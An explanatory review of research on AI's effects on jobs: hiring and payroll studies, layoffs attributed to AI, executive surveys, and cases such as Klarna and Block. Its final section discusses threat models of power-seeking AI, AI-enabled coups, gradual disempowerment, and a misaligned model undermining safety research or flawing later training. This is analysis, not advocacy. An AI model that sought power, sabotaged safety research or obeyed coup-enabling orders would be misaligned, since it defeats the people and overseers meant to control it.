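Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, offer a possible explanation. They used online résumés and job advertisements from about 281,000 US firms, and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its operations, which 10,433 had done by March 2025. In the six quarters from the start of 2023, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to the others, while the trend in senior employment did not change. Junior staff at adopting firms became less likely to leave, but junior hiring fell by much more.

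Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. A firm that hires a trainee is partly paying for work the trainee will do years later, so it might stop hiring trainees before AI can do the job. They could not test this explanation directly. If it is right and firms expected too much of AI, some of the lost junior jobs may come back.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) blame interest rates instead. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, and the increase became the sharpest in four decades. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reports that Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements fell faster in occupations exposed to AI, but that the faster fall began before ChatGPT's release. Technical hiring at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied also began to fall in March 2022.

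Interest rates explain the start of the decline better than they explain why it continued. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for other causes, the fall among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. By then AI was more capable and more firms were using it. The review also mentions remote work as a possible cause, because new staff learn more slowly away from colleagues, which makes them less attractive to hire. AI probably explains more of the gap that opened after 2024 than of the initial drop in hiring.

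### Studies that find no loss

The most serious challenge comes from Denmark, where researchers could check whether firms that used AI were responsible for the decline. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and accounting.

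A Danish study ruled out average effects of AI chatbots on earnings or hours larger than 2%, two years after ChatGPT's release. The number of young people in jobs exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others. Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, so strict labour law does not explain the result.

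Saving time did not shorten paid hours, because people found other things to do. About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work, some of them new, such as checking what the AI had written.

The Danish and American results may be compatible. The Danish data end in December 2024, and encouraging people to use a chatbot is a smaller change than rebuilding a department around AI. Even at workplaces that combined encouragement with training and their own chatbots, only 28% of workers used a chatbot every day. A firm might also hire fewer graduates because its managers have read about AI, whether or not its current staff use it. But the Danish study shows that a fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI does not prove that firms using AI caused it.

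Broad measures of the US labour market also show little sign of disruption. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure barely changed in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. SIEPR reports that unemployment among the most exposed fifth of workers has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points among the least exposed. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5% of firms said AI had affected how many people they employed, and as many reported gains as losses.

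National figures can miss a problem that affects only people at the start of their careers. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* links AI exposure to falling employment only among younger workers. Their employment is falling mainly because fewer of them move straight into a job from outside the workforce, as many students do when they graduate. Someone who stays in education because jobs are scarce does not count as unemployed, so the effect on the unemployment rate is small.

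Other studies have found that firms using AI grow. SIEPR cites research by Ramp, the payments company behind the freelancer study, which found that employment rose by 10% in the two years after firms adopted business versions of AI tools. *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) found that firms with Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hires. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes a study that compared the same industries in different states and found "essentially the opposite" of job losses in workplaces exposed to AI.

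Baird and colleagues also studied Copilot and got nearly the opposite result from Raymond and Dillon. One reason may be that growing firms are more likely to buy new tools. When Raymond and Dillon simply compared adopters with other firms before and after ChatGPT's release, adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to the other firms, but their technical workforce grew by 6.7%. Both results reflected a hiring boom at the adopting firms in 2021, so neither measures Copilot's effect.

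The two Copilot studies also measured different things. Baird and colleagues measured whether a firm hired any software engineers in a month, while Raymond and Dillon found the main fall in the number of technical workers a firm hired when it hired at all. Some of the growth may still be real, especially outside the large, established firms that Raymond and Dillon studied. A small company that could not afford to develop its own software might hire its first programmers once AI makes the work cheaper.

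### What the null results can rule out

A study may find no clear job losses because there were none or because it was too imprecise to detect them. Meng and Chen tried to estimate how large a loss the American studies could have missed.

Meng and Chen started with surveys of how much people use AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, working Americans spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their work hours. In the period they examined most closely, an hour of work with AI saved about 22 minutes.

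Suppose a company has 100 full-time employees who spend 5% of their time using AI. That adds up to the hours of five full-time workers, and using AI saves them the equivalent of 1.8 jobs. In the most extreme case that Meng and Chen consider, the company cuts all 1.8 jobs. A loss that small is hard to detect when employment can change by several percent for other reasons.

Meng and Chen repeated the Budget Lab's comparison using government survey data up to early 2026. They estimated that employment in more exposed occupations had grown by about 1% relative to less exposed ones, with a margin of error from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 8%. If employers had turned all the saved time into job losses, the fall would have been roughly 4.5%, which is just inside that range.

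Meng and Chen express the same result per hour of AI use. Each hour people spend using AI saves 0.36 hours, and the data are consistent with a loss of up to 0.39 hours of employment. It is therefore possible that every hour saved became an hour of lost employment, but the data do not show that any did, and the best estimate is a slight increase in employment.

The result is close enough that different assumptions could reverse it. Meng and Chen made several choices about method after seeing the results. For one version of the comparison, an earlier calculation with fewer simulations ruled out the extreme case, but the more precise one did not. Their second comparison, modelled on a different study, had a clearer result, with an upper limit of 0.45 against 0.35 hours saved. Both comparisons depend on people knowing how much time AI saves them. They may also miss work that AI does without an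 employee using it, which is how a firm might replace an entire job.

The Danish results are more informative than the American ones on this point. In a separate calculation, Meng and Chen found that job losses linked to employers' encouragement of chatbots were equivalent to at most about a third of the work time AI saved. This assumes that only young workers lost jobs and that workers who used AI because their employer encouraged it saved as much time as other users. If those assumptions hold, Danish employers did not turn most of the saved time into job cuts in the first two years.

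### Call centres

Customer support is one of the occupations where AI seems most likely to replace people. SIEPR describes a study of a large call centre where an AI assistant increased the number of problems staff solved per hour by 15%, and by about 30% among novices. With a 15% increase, a call centre could handle the same number of problems with 13% fewer staff.

Employment figures alone may not show whether call centres have cut jobs because of AI. A company in a rich country that wants to save money can also move the work to a country with lower wages, so a fall in the rich country's call-centre jobs could reflect AI, offshoring or both.

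US payroll records suggest that AI's effect on customer support jobs depends on workers' age. SIEPR's review shows that employment of young customer service representatives has fallen since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older ones has stayed fairly stable or grown.

### Fewer openings, but little evidence of savings

The studies that find substitution mostly find firms hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing existing staff. Cutting hiring is an easier way for a firm to shrink, because it avoids severance pay and the loss of experienced people. Any saving on wages therefore builds up slowly. At the rate Raymond and Dillon estimated, a firm would take about two years to reduce its technical workforce by 3.5%.

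Firms have also changed the work they advertise for. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used an AI model to judge which tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements generative AI could speed up substantially. The average share of such tasks fell during 2023 and later partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, about 52% of the decline came from firms advertising fewer of the more exposed kinds of job, and 39.5% came from rewriting similar jobs to include fewer exposed tasks. A company might still advertise for a marketing assistant but ask for more client work and less drafting. Advertisements are an imperfect guide to what people do once hired, and the study does not prove that AI caused the changes.

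Raymond and Dillon also estimated how much Copilot contributed to the wider slump in technical hiring. Between 2022 and 2024, hiring at the firms they studied fell by 29%. Copilot would account for about 10% of that fall if the average effect of a review applied to every firm, and about 51% if every adopter responded as strongly as the firms that adopted because of a review. Even the higher estimate leaves about half the fall to other causes, such as interest rates and the end of the hiring boom.

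None of the studies that found less hiring measured whether firms saved money. Raymond and Dillon knew which firms had bought Copilot and how many people they hired, but not how much software those firms produced. A firm that hired fewer programmers might have got the same work done for less, or it might have produced less. The payroll and résumé studies have the same gap. Stevens's study of payments did compare spending on AI with spending on labour, but it covers only freelancers.

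Humlum and Vestergaard came closest to measuring savings on employees, because they had records of each workplace's spending on wages. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut their wage bills relative to others. Managers may still have expected savings later. Raymond and Dillon say such expectations could explain some of the fall in hiring, as do Hosseini and Lichtinger. If so, some firms began hiring less before they knew whether AI would save them money.

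## Is AI the real reason when firms say it caused job cuts?

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month. The number of jobs AI took over may be quite different, because a company can also name AI when it only expects the technology to do the work, when it needs money to pay for AI, or when it would have cut the jobs anyway.

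### How the counts work

Goldman's economists counted a cut only if a company announced layoffs and gave AI as the reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a similar count every month. Its total since 2023 had reached 214,218 by the end of November 2026, including 20,992 cuts that month, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The total through October was therefore about 193,000, or 15,000 fewer than Goldman's figure.

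Neither count involves checking whether software now does the work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the Challenger figures reflect the reasons employers give and don't independently measure what drove each cut. A company that dismisses 1,000 people partly because of AI and partly because of weak sales can therefore add all 1,000 to the AI total.

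The Challenger count also includes planned cuts, which a company may make slowly or abandon. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), so some of those jobs may exist for several more years.

In other ways the counts are too low, because they miss hiring freezes, posts left empty after someone leaves, and companies that prefer not to mention AI. These gaps are large, since the payroll and hiring studies mostly found that firms hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing staff. Goldman modelled AI's net drag on employment in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026, roughly twice the monthly average in its own layoff tally.

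The monthly figures vary too much to be a good measure of what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and nearly 21,000 in November. AI's usefulness did not fall by anything like the 97% that the figures fell between May and October. A few large employers can account for most of a month's cuts, and November's AI cuts came more from insurers and makers of consumer goods than earlier ones had, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

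### Four reasons to name AI

The table separates four situations that can produce the same announcement. A company can be in more than one of them at once.

| Why the company cuts jobs | What outsiders should see if this is true |
|---|---|
| AI already does the work | The work continues with fewer people, and managers can name the tasks AI took over |
| Managers expect AI to do the work | Output holds up if they were right; delays, poor service or rehiring follow if they were wrong |
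| The company needs money for AI | Spending on AI rises as payroll falls, and some of the old work may simply stop |
| AI is an excuse | The cuts match earlier plans or poor results, and the remaining staff work much as before |

The clearest examples of AI already doing employees' work are in customer service. The software company Salesforce cut 4,000 support jobs in September 2025. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, sees this as a sign that AI is already affecting such jobs, according to a Financial Times analysis republished by The Irish Times. The payments company Klarna said its chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. Both companies supplied the evidence themselves, but Klarna's claim is specific enough to check.

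A company can cut jobs to pay for AI even if AI can do none of the departing workers' tasks. Atlassian, which makes project management software, said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 jobs would "self-fund further investment in AI". Autodesk, which makes design software, gave a similar reason for cutting about 1,000 jobs in January, mostly in sales. Microsoft and Meta have also said they needed to cut staff to free up cash, according to *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026).

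Workers may explain a job cut differently from their employer. Oracle, a database and cloud computing company, cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 and attributed the cuts to increased investment in AI. A strategist who lost her job there told the Financial Times that managers had pressured staff to use AI and that staff were training "something that [would] ultimately replace us". If she is right, Oracle was both raising money for AI and expecting AI to do some of the work.

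Cases where a company uses AI as an excuse are the hardest to document, because the company has little reason to admit it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that some companies engage in "AI washing", blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and that AI is also displacing some workers. He gave no percentage. Companies also make big cuts for ordinary reasons in good years. Fortune (2026) reported that cuts at two growing companies, 14,000 jobs at Amazon and 1,700 at ASML, a maker of chipmaking equipment, looked more like trimming corporate bloat than automation.

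### Block's 4,000 job cuts

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, shows how hard it is to assign a real case to one row of the table. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would dismiss more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that he told shareholders a much smaller team, "using the tools we're building", could do more and do it better. He was describing tools still under development, so the decision seems to have rested at least partly on expectations.

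Block had reasons other than AI to cut jobs. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Weeks before Dorsey announced the cuts, Block was already warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs, as Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*. A 10% cut would have been about 1,000 jobs, a quarter of the number he announced. Ordinary cost-cutting could therefore explain some of the job cuts, but the earlier plan doesn't explain why Block went on to cut 40% of its staff.

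In August, Dorsey said that AI was helping Block develop and ship products faster despite the cuts, and that other businesses could copy its approach (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). This is some evidence that AI was not only an excuse. But Dorsey's reputation depended on the decision, and nobody knows what Block would have produced with its old workforce. A company can also ship faster because it has dropped projects or removed layers of management.

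Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, doubts that automation is the main reason for the job cuts that firms attribute to AI. He told the Financial Times he had seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating much work, and he thinks many of them want to "impress" investors.

Block's share price seems to support him. The shares closed at $54.53 on the day of the announcement and rose to nearly $69 in after-hours trading, a gain of about 26%. But Block reported the same day that its quarterly gross profit had grown 24% from a year earlier, which may also have pleased investors.

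But the Financial Times found that fewer than half of AI-related job cut announcements over the past year were followed by a higher share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, companies that had cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq stock index. The announcements may not have caused this, since many of the companies made software and their shares had already fallen because investors feared competition from AI. The results suggest that blaming AI is an unreliable way to impress investors, but executives may not have known this when they cited AI, and Block's share price jump was the best-known example.

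Critics also point out that US productivity growth has not sped up as it should if AI were replacing large numbers of workers. That is a good argument that mass automation isn't happening, but it can't settle whether AI caused the layoffs that firms attributed to it. Those 208,000 layoffs, spread over three and a half years, are less than 0.2% of US employment, so national productivity figures would barely change even if AI had taken over every one of the jobs.

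### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys of executives seem to contradict one another, with the share of companies cutting staff ranging from 4% to 80%. The 80% figure comes from Gartner (2026), which surveyed large companies already trying out AI agents or other automation. The 4% figure comes from the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), which covers businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, reports a survey of finance chiefs at companies of all sizes. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* compares what executives expected with what they reported a year later.

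| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, third quarter of 2025 | Has your workforce shrunk? | About 80% yes |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 finance executives, late 2025 | Which roles will AI replace? | 50% none, 44% some, 6% unsure |
| New York Fed | Service firms that use AI, August 2026 | Have you laid off workers because of AI in the past six months? | 4% yes |
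| McKinsey | Executives in 2025 and 2026 | Will AI reduce your headcount? Did it? | 32% expected it, 14% reported it |

Gartner's 80% figure needs the most care because its announcement describes companies that use automation and have reduced their workforce, not companies that did so because of automation. According to S&P Global, 83% of the companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of big firms around the world, had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, so Gartner might have found something close to 80% even among large companies that had never tried an AI agent.

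In Gartner's survey, companies that reported high returns from automation had cut staff at nearly the same rate as companies that reported modest or negative returns. If most cuts had followed from AI doing the work well, the companies with the best results should have cut more often. Gartner, which sells advice on how to adopt AI, concludes that companies should invest more in people who can guide the technology, but the survey doesn't prove that this would work better.

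The share of companies that cut jobs is also a poor measure of how many jobs were lost. If 100 companies have 1,000 employees each, and 80 of those companies cut five jobs each, then 80% of the companies have cut jobs but only 0.4% of the jobs are gone.

That is close to what finance chiefs predicted. Baslandze and colleagues calculated from their answers that AI would reduce US employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or just under 0.4%, with a 95% range of 262,000 to 741,000. Executives at companies with 500 or more workers expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% on average, while those at smaller companies expected almost no change or a slight increase. Surveys of big companies will therefore show more cuts than surveys of all companies.

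The job loss that finance chiefs predicted is about three and a half times the 142,393 cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026. If the prediction was right, most of those jobs disappeared without an announcement that named AI. But it may have been too high, since McKinsey's respondents were more than twice as likely to expect AI-related reductions as to report them a year later. The gap did not make them more cautious, and 39% expected AI to reduce headcount over the following year.

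The New York Fed asked a narrower question than the others, about layoffs caused by AI within six months. Few service firms reported any, and no manufacturers did. Among service firms that used AI, 15% said they had hired fewer people than they would have without it, 13% said they had hired more, and just over a third had retrained staff. At the typical service firm using AI, only 17% of workers used it, so many of these businesses had not yet tried anything that could replace a department.

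Even the 4% figure depends on executives knowing why they cut jobs and being willing to say. They may exaggerate AI's role to look modern or play it down to avoid bad publicity. Executives have less incentive to impress investors in an anonymous survey, which may be one reason the answers sound less dramatic than company announcements.

### Klarna brings back human agents

Klarna is the best-known company to have retreated from a plan to replace workers with AI, though it retreated only partly. In early 2024 it launched a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology and said it did the work of 700 agents. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted in May 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna began a pilot that recruited students, professionals and entrepreneurs to talk to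 customers.

The chatbot was still handling two-thirds of customer inquiries, and Klarna hoped the new agents would replace thousands of workers at outside contractors, according to Customer Experience Dive. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring the freelance agents. By November 2025 Siemiatkowski was claiming that the chatbot did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

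Klarna had fewer than 3,000 employees in February 2026, down from more than 7,000 in 2022, and Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according to *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026). He said Klarna would get there without layoffs because about 20% of staff leave each year. The arithmetic is plausible, since a company that started with 7,000 people, lost 20% a year and hired nobody would have about 2,900 after four years.

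According to CX Foundation (2026), Siemiatkowski has also said that nobody at Klarna lost their job to the chatbot, because the company used fewer outside contractors and left vacancies unfilled. GPA, however, reports layoffs when the chatbot arrived. If Siemiatkowski is right, Klarna replaced a lot of human work without the kind of layoff that Goldman's economists count. The contractors' employees may have lost work, but Klarna's headcount would not include them. Some of the fall since 2022 may also have happened before Klarna had a chatbot.

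Klarna's experience therefore supports two of the explanations in the table. The chatbot did take over many simple inquiries, but managers overestimated how well it would handle the rest. Other companies have also started rehiring after AI layoffs because the expected savings did not appear, according to IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* (2026). It is hard to know how common this is, because a company that regrets a cut can quietly hire contractors or leave the extra work to the remaining staff, and outsiders would not recognize either as a reversal.

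### Cutting before the results are in

Many executives have cut staff, or planned to, before they could tell whether AI was paying off. In March 2026 Tim Walsh, chief executive of the accounting firm KPMG, said most companies could not yet see a return on the AI they were using, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). Yet in KPMG's survey the previous summer, 35% of chief executives worldwide had said they planned AI-related job cuts in some areas within two to five years.

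In *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that managers who have spent heavily on AI must show a financial return, and that cutting the wage bill is a quick way to produce one. He and his colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years, and found that AI-related job cuts became more frequent as investment announcements did. Some companies dismissed people before they invested, to raise the money.

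Ma's pattern is weak evidence by itself, because two things can rise together during an AI boom without one causing the other. But people who deal with these companies describe the same pressure. Leggett told the Financial Times that she increasingly sees boards ordering managers to automate large parts of customer service. Helen Poitevin, the analyst behind Gartner's survey, said many chief executives use layoffs to show quick returns from AI. Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, described technology companies reorganising themselves to justify their AI spending (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*).

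A premature cut is evidence of pressure on managers even when it isn't evidence of replacement, because the manager has given up workers of known value for savings that depend partly on a guess. Some managers may do this without pressure because they sincerely believe AI will soon do the work. But that belief better explains a company that cuts slowly and keeps checking its results than one that dismisses thousands of people at once.

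A company that uses AI as an excuse for job cuts is under pressure to reduce costs or please investors, but it may give AI no more access to its systems than before. A company that cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work has a stronger reason to hand that work over quickly, since the people who did it have gone. If the AI then performs badly, managers must either admit the mistake, as Siemiatkowski partly did, or rely on the system anyway.

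## Does cost pressure lead firms to take risks with dangerous AI?

Studies of hiring, payroll and layoffs measure how far AI replaces workers, not whether it is dangerous. An insurance company that replaces its claims staff with a chatbot may save money, but the saving alone doesn't give anyone a harmful capability. There are three further arguments that cost pressure could lead to danger. First, the fees the company pays for the chatbot may help fund stronger AI systems. Second, the company may give an AI system the access its staff had, and lose people who could have objected to a dangerous instruction. Third, competition among AI developers may reward those who go ahead before anyone has established that a system is safe.

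Financial records support the argument about fees fairly well. There is also good evidence that at least one leading developer is speeding up, but much less evidence that competition makes developers neglect safety. The argument about losing people who could object rests mostly on reasoning about AI systems that don't exist yet.

### Why a doubtful system can be tempting

Two of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument concern temptation. One is that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, business strategy or persuasion. The other is that it will be much harder to build versions of these systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but are still "at least superficially attractive to deploy".

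In 2021, Carlsmith gave the premise about incentives an 80% chance of being true and the premise about difficulty a 40% chance, each time assuming that the earlier premises held. He put the chance of all six premises being true by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

A company could rationally choose a dangerous AI system because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 million can choose between two models that do equally well in tests. One costs $1 million a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The other costs $2 million a year and is safe. The cheaper model's expected damage is $10 million a year, so society would be better off with the safe one. But the company can lose at most $500 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year. The cheaper model therefore costs the company $1.5 million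 a year in total, which is still less than the safe one. The company would choose the cheaper model even if it knew the odds, and in practice it probably wouldn't know them.

Carlsmith's main risk factors for the deployment of dangerous AI include externalities, competition and the number of people who could deploy it. If twenty companies could deploy a dangerous system, the most optimistic or reckless of them could do so even if the rest chose not to, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

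### Customers pay for stronger systems

AI developers spend much of their revenue on compute. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, reports that the company's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost 160% of revenue in 2025, or about $7.3 billion, and 48% in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Anthropic therefore roughly doubled its rate of spending on compute and infrastructure, even as their share of its revenue fell.

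Anthropic has received far more money from investors than from customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $141 billion raised, of which the company still had $131 billion. This suggests that customers have paid for most of what it has spent.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for compute and better models bring in more revenue. He found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Huxiu puts Anthropic's spending commitments for computing services and leases at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, which the company could hardly afford unless customers gave AI much more work.

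It is less clear how much of this revenue comes from replacing workers. Stevens's lower estimate was that firms spent about $0.03 on AI for each $1 they cut from freelancers. If all of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 had come from firms replacing workers at that rate, its customers would have cut about $540 billion of labour. That is six months' pay for more than 13 million people earning $80,000 a year, and neither payroll data nor layoff counts suggest losses near that size. At his higher estimate of $0.30, the figure would be about 1.4 million people, which is easier to believe but still several times the number of US layoffs that employers have blamed on AI. So a good part of the money probably comes from firms that use AI alongside their staff, and their spending funds stronger models just as much as spending by firms that cut jobs.

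No single customer has much reason to hold back. A firm that paid Anthropic $1 million in those six months supplied about 1/16,000 of its revenue, and the next model would have been hardly any weaker without that money. Any harm from a stronger model would fall almost entirely on others, as it would if a person rented a server to an escaped AI system.

Revenue can also pay for safety research, and a model that finds flaws in software can help the people who fix them. The accounts show that customers pay for more capable AI, but they can't show whether its developers will keep it under control.

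### Losing the people who could refuse

A clerk who pays invoices may also notice when one looks wrong. A firm that automates the job gives an AI system access to the payment account and may lose this informal check.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies this point to people who want to seize power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems loyal only to the leader could replace them, the leader would no longer need their cooperation, and strikes or civil disobedience might achieve nothing.

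In one of Forethought's scenarios, a leading AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to have stricter ethical limits, but managers argue successfully that these would harm productivity. The finished system therefore obeys any legal instruction, including ones that could later help someone stage a coup. The managers could simply want the work done faster, without planning a coup themselves, so the scenario is relevant to cost pressure as well as ambition.

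An AI system can also refuse an instruction, and Forethought recommends that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups. A well-trained model might be more likely to refuse than an employee who depends on their salary. But copies of one model tend to make the same decision. If 20 employees each have a 10% chance of objecting to an order, and they decide independently, there is about an 88% chance that at least one objects. If 20 copies of a model with the same 10% chance replace them, and all respond in the same way, the chance is only 10%.

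Forethought's argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems that existed in April 2025, when Forethought published the report. The argument also applies much better to armies, governments and AI developers than to most firms. When a supermarket automates its stock orders, for example, the workers it replaces would rarely have been asked to do anything dangerous that they could refuse.

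Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose control even if nobody plans a coup and no AI system schemes against people. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers spend much of what they earn on things they want. If AI did most of the work, more of the income would go to the AI's owners. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to look after its citizens, and the companies earning those profits could use them to influence laws and public opinion.

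Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms drive this process. A firm that kept strict human oversight of its AI would be slower and more expensive than one that didn't, and would eventually lose its customers. Firms would also stop training people for work they expected AI to take over, and some may already be doing this by hiring fewer junior staff. Each decision could make sense for the firm even if together they left almost everyone worse off.

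The weakest step in the argument is the claim that oversight makes a firm uncompetitive. Lijo's calculations showed that a firm can lose money by checking AI's work too little, and Klarna brought back some human agents after its service got worse. But both examples concern mistakes that hurt the firm itself. Where mistakes harm other people instead, or where AI makes fewer mistakes than the people checking it, a firm has a financial reason to check less. Kulveit and colleagues also report that the wage share has been very stable, so the broad shift they fear hasn't yet shown up in the long-run figures they cite.

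AI developers have handed more of their work to AI than most firms have. Anthropic's prospectus says its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The prospectus warns that a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's average engineer produces eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. If engineers had once read every line, and still read at the same speed for the same number of hours, they would now read about an eighth of it. AI can review the rest, but then there are fewer people to notice a problem.

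These warnings confirm that a developer has given AI systems access to the work where a hidden flaw could matter most, though they don't show that anything has gone wrong, since a prospectus has to list things that might. Saving on wages can't be the main reason for giving that access. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later, so the company has little need to save on salaries.

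### Speed at Anthropic

For a company building AI, the more valuable saving is time. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free.

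METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

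Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That explanation is plausible, and the redaction is an example of competition limiting what the public can learn about a risk.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, calculates how much faster researchers must work for overall AI progress to double. She treats progress as the product of more training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast, and she allows a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the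 square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Because the easy discoveries are made first, she puts today's figure at about ten times.

This is a rough model, and Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower. But she adds that Anthropic probably couldn't have matched the speed-up no matter how many people it hired. If she is right, a developer's motive for using AI is better understood as gaining speed than as saving on labour.

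Anthropic's safety policy treats such acceleration as a warning sign. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's prospectus said in early November that the company "may imminently meet" this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document dated one day earlier said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company expects its research to go.

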